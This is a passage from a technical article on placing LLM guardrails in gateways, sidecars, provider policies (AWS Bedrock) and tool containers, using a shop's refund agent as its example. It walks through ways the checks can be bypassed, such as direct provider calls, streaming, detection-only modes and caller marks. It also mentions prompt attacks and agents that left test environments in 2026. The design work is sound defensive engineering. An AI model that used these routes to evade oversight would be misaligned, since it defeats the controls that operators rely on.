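| A sidecar | The sidecar, if the team moves the key there | A direct call fails if the sidecar has the only key, and otherwise succeeds |
| The provider | The application | The provider rejects the request or applies the guardrail anyway |
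| A container around the tools | Whoever held it before | The model answers without a check, but the container still limits the tools |

### A gateway with the only key

A gateway can control an application's model requests much as PyPy's controller controlled a script's file requests. To set this up, the online shop's security team would take three steps:

1. It gives a new provider key to the gateway and cancels the old one, since copies of the old key may remain in the application's settings.
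2. It gives the application a different key, which works only at the gateway.
3. It adds network rules that stop the application from connecting to the provider directly.

Without the third step, a developer in a hurry could open a personal account with the provider and use its key. The team could also block every destination the application doesn't need. That would also help against a compromised dependency that sends stolen data to an attacker's web address without ever calling a model.

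AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* shows how to build such rules. The application runs on a private network with no internet connection and reaches Bedrock through a single entry point. A policy at that entry point lists who may call which models. If the policy lists only the gateway, the application's direct calls fail, whichever library it uses. AWS warns that the policy works only if traffic has to pass through the entry point.

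In the kettle example, a gateway could check four of the six crossings before they take effect, compared with three for OpenAI's documented checks. The four are the customer's message, the conversation that agent A passes to agent B, B's request to look up the order, and the final answer. The gateway could check these because they all travel in model requests or responses. It could not stop the search query or inspect the search result before B reads it, because the hosted search runs on OpenAI's servers.

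A team has to find out which of those messages its gateway checks. TrueFoundry's gateway, which is like Portkey's, doesn't apply output guardrails to streamed answers, so a developer who turns on streaming to shorten the wait loses the output check even though the application still uses the gateway. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a detection-only mode in which the gateway records problems but lets the messages through. Kong recommends this mode for testing new rules, but somebody has to remember to turn on enforcement afterwards.

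The gateway also has less information than the application. It can read a request for an $80 refund, but it doesn't have the price the customer paid unless the application supplies it or the gateway can look it up.

The biggest drawback is that one service now holds the credentials for many applications, so a flaw in it can affect all of them. Two advisories from 21 May 2026 describe such flaws in LiteLLM's gateway. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47101* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that an ordinary user could create a key with more rights than their own. The gateway checked what each key allowed, but not whether the user creating it was entitled to grant those rights.

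The second flaw allowed some users to make themselves administrators. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-47102*, this gave them control over all users, keys, models and stored prompts. Both flaws required a valid account on the gateway, so a customer who could only message the shop's assistant could not exploit them. Red Hat's *Bug 2480634 (CVE-2026-47102)* (2026) lists versions before 1.83.10 as affected, but the flaw in creating keys remained until 1.83.14, so a team needed at least 1.83.14 to fix both.

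A gateway still gives the security team one service to patch instead of a guardrail library in every application. The team needs to protect that service and plan for outages, because every application loses access to its model when the gateway stops. An emergency copy of the provider's key in each application would keep them running, but would also let requests bypass the check again.

### A sidecar beside the application

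A sidecar serves one application. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, for instance, can run in a container next to the agent's. In mosiddi's example, the two containers share a pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes starts and stops together. They communicate over the machine's internal network connection, so requests don't have to travel to a distant gateway.

Developers can connect a sidecar in two ways, and the choice determines whether the sidecar can enforce anything. In the first, the application asks the sidecar for a verdict and then carries out the action itself. In Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, for example, the application (the "host") sends a "snapshot" of the situation, receives a verdict such as "allow" or "deny", and applies it. If hostile code in the application ignores the verdict or never asks for one, the action goes ahead.

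In the second arrangement, the application sends the action to the sidecar, which checks it and then carries it out with a credential that only the sidecar holds. Hostile code can still send requests, but it can't use the credential without the check.

Network rules help less with a sidecar than with a gateway. Containers in one pod normally share a network address, so an ordinary rule that lets the sidecar reach the payment service also lets the application reach it. Access therefore has to depend on a credential that only the sidecar holds.

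A sidecar may also have to trust the application's account of what happened earlier. Microsoft's policy engine keeps no record between requests so that operators can run many copies of it. Each request therefore has to carry its own context, and if that context omits a confidential document the agent has read, the engine can't consider it. A sidecar that carries out every tool call could keep its own record, but its developers would then have to store and protect it.

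Unlike with a gateway, each application needs its own sidecar, which uses memory and needs updates. But a flaw in one sidecar exposes one application's credentials instead of the whole organisation's, and a crash stops only that application.

### Guardrails that the provider enforces

The company that runs the model can also refuse unguarded requests. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced a condition for access policies, the rules that determine what each user or application may do in an AWS account. For the shop, such a policy would amount to this:

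```
the shop's application may call Amazon's models
    only if the request names guardrail G, version 3
```

The application keeps its own credentials and names the guardrail in each request. AWS rejects the request if the name is missing or different, and otherwise runs the guardrail on its own computers. Hostile code that takes over the application can use its credentials, but it can't remove the guardrail or alter it in memory.

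Administrators have to add the condition themselves. Without it, callers can bypass the guardrail, according to *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation*, by the monitoring company Datadog. Datadog offers an automatic test that looks for policies without the condition.

AWS also published an organisation-wide rule that rejects any direct model call without a guardrail. The rule accepts any guardrail so that teams can use different ones. A team could therefore satisfy it with a guardrail that checks almost nothing, unless a stricter policy applies to that team's account.

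Even the right guardrail can depend on how the application labels its prompts. For some kinds of request, AWS requires the application to mark which part of the prompt came from the user. Without these marks, the filter doesn't catch prompt attacks, such as attempts to override the model's instructions. A developer can satisfy the access policy and still leave out the marks.

Since April 2026, administrators have been able to apply a guardrail to every Bedrock model call in an account or organisation, so the application no longer has to name it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes two modes. "Comprehensive" checks everything, while "Selective" relies on callers to mark the text that needs checking, which reduces unnecessary processing.

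AWS's earlier guide to the same feature, *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), tells administrators to ignore callers' marks so that nobody can use them to bypass the input check. But the sample policy directly below that instruction sets Bedrock to honour the marks, so administrators could easily have left the bypass open by copying it.

If a request falls under several guardrails, Bedrock applies all of them and uses the strictest setting. A developer can therefore add checks but can't weaken the organisation's. Bedrock also returns an error if a call goes to a model that guardrails don't support, such as one that produces embeddings. This could interrupt the shop's help-page search, but it prevents calls from going unchecked without warning, which a developer has to test for in OpenAI's Guardrails client. Administrators can now exclude particular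 models from enforcement, which would restore the search but leave its text unchecked.

The arrangement has other costs and limits:

- AWS charges for each guardrail that it applies, and administrators have to set up enforcement separately in every region.
- A wrong identifier in the organisation's policy can leave the safeguards unenforced and also stop applications from using the models.
- The rules cover Bedrock only. An application that calls another provider needs another check there.
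- The provider receives the text before its guardrail runs, so the guardrail can't keep personal details inside the company.

Logging can create another copy of those details. AWS doesn't record prompts and answers by default, but if a company turns on logging, the logs contain the user's text from before the guardrail masked anything. AWS advises companies to encrypt these logs and restrict who can read them.

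When the provider enforces the policies, nobody has to update a wrapper in every application, but someone still has to review what the policies cover and keep them up to date. AWS warns that rules based on prohibitions may need changes when it adds a new way to call a model.

### Containers and virtual machines around tools

Operators can also restrict an agent's tools from outside the application, whatever its guardrail does, by running them in a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of processes to which the operating system gives a restricted view of the computer, usually with its own files and network settings. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Containers use fewer resources, but they normally share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core can let code escape the container.

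Some tools add another layer between a container and the host. One of them, gVisor, intercepts the requests that a container's programs make to the operating system. Rigo agreed that gVisor was similar to PyPy's sandbox, but said PyPy's worked at a slightly higher level and was more portable.

Isolation works well when a task needs few connections. For example, when an assistant writes a short program to answer a question about sales figures, the application can run that program in a container with a copy of the figures, no network connection and no provider key. If the program deletes every file it can find, it destroys only the copy. The application has to send the data in and treat whatever comes back as untrusted, and starting a container takes time and memory.

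The shop's refund tool is harder to isolate because it has to contact the payment service. An operator can block every other connection, but the container will still let fraudulent refunds through. Similarly, isolation can limit an email agent to the company's mail server but can't stop it from sending a message to someone who shouldn't receive it. In both cases, somebody still has to check the actions that isolation permits.

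AI companies disclosed in 2026 that agents had left test environments, so operators can't assume that isolation will always hold. They can reduce the damage from an escape by keeping valuable credentials off the machine that runs the agent.

### Context from inside, enforcement from outside

Microsoft points out that an agent can safely use a Slack token to post a meeting summary, but the same token becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. An ordinary access policy can't account for what the agent has read unless another component tracks it.

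A check inside the application is well placed to do so, because the application manages the conversation and the tool calls. An outside check is better placed to stop an action. The shop could combine them for refunds:

1. The model requests a refund of $40 for an order.
2. A check inside the application looks at the conversation. If the customer never asked for a refund and the agent has just read a web page, the check holds the request for a person to review.
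3. Otherwise, the application sends the request to a separate refund service, which alone holds the credential for making payments.
4. The refund service looks up the order in the shop's records. It refuses if the amount, together with earlier refunds, exceeds the price paid.
5. If the request passes, the refund service makes the payment.

Let I be the set of actions that the inside check allows and O the set that the outside check allows. The actions that can go ahead are then:

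```
application intact:         I ∩ O
application compromised:    O
```

While the application works properly, both checks protect the shop. If hostile code takes over the application, it can skip the second step or misreport the conversation, but it can't refund more than customers paid. It could still issue many unjustified refunds within that limit, so the refund service might also need a daily maximum.

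This works only if the outside check doesn't rely on the application for permission to do more. If the refund service allowed larger refunds whenever the application reported a manager's approval, hostile code could send the same report. The manager should approve the refund directly with the refund service, through a login that the agent's process can't use. The service can still use the application's reports as a reason to refuse. If the application reports that the agent has just read an untrusted page, the service can wait for a person to approve even a small refund.
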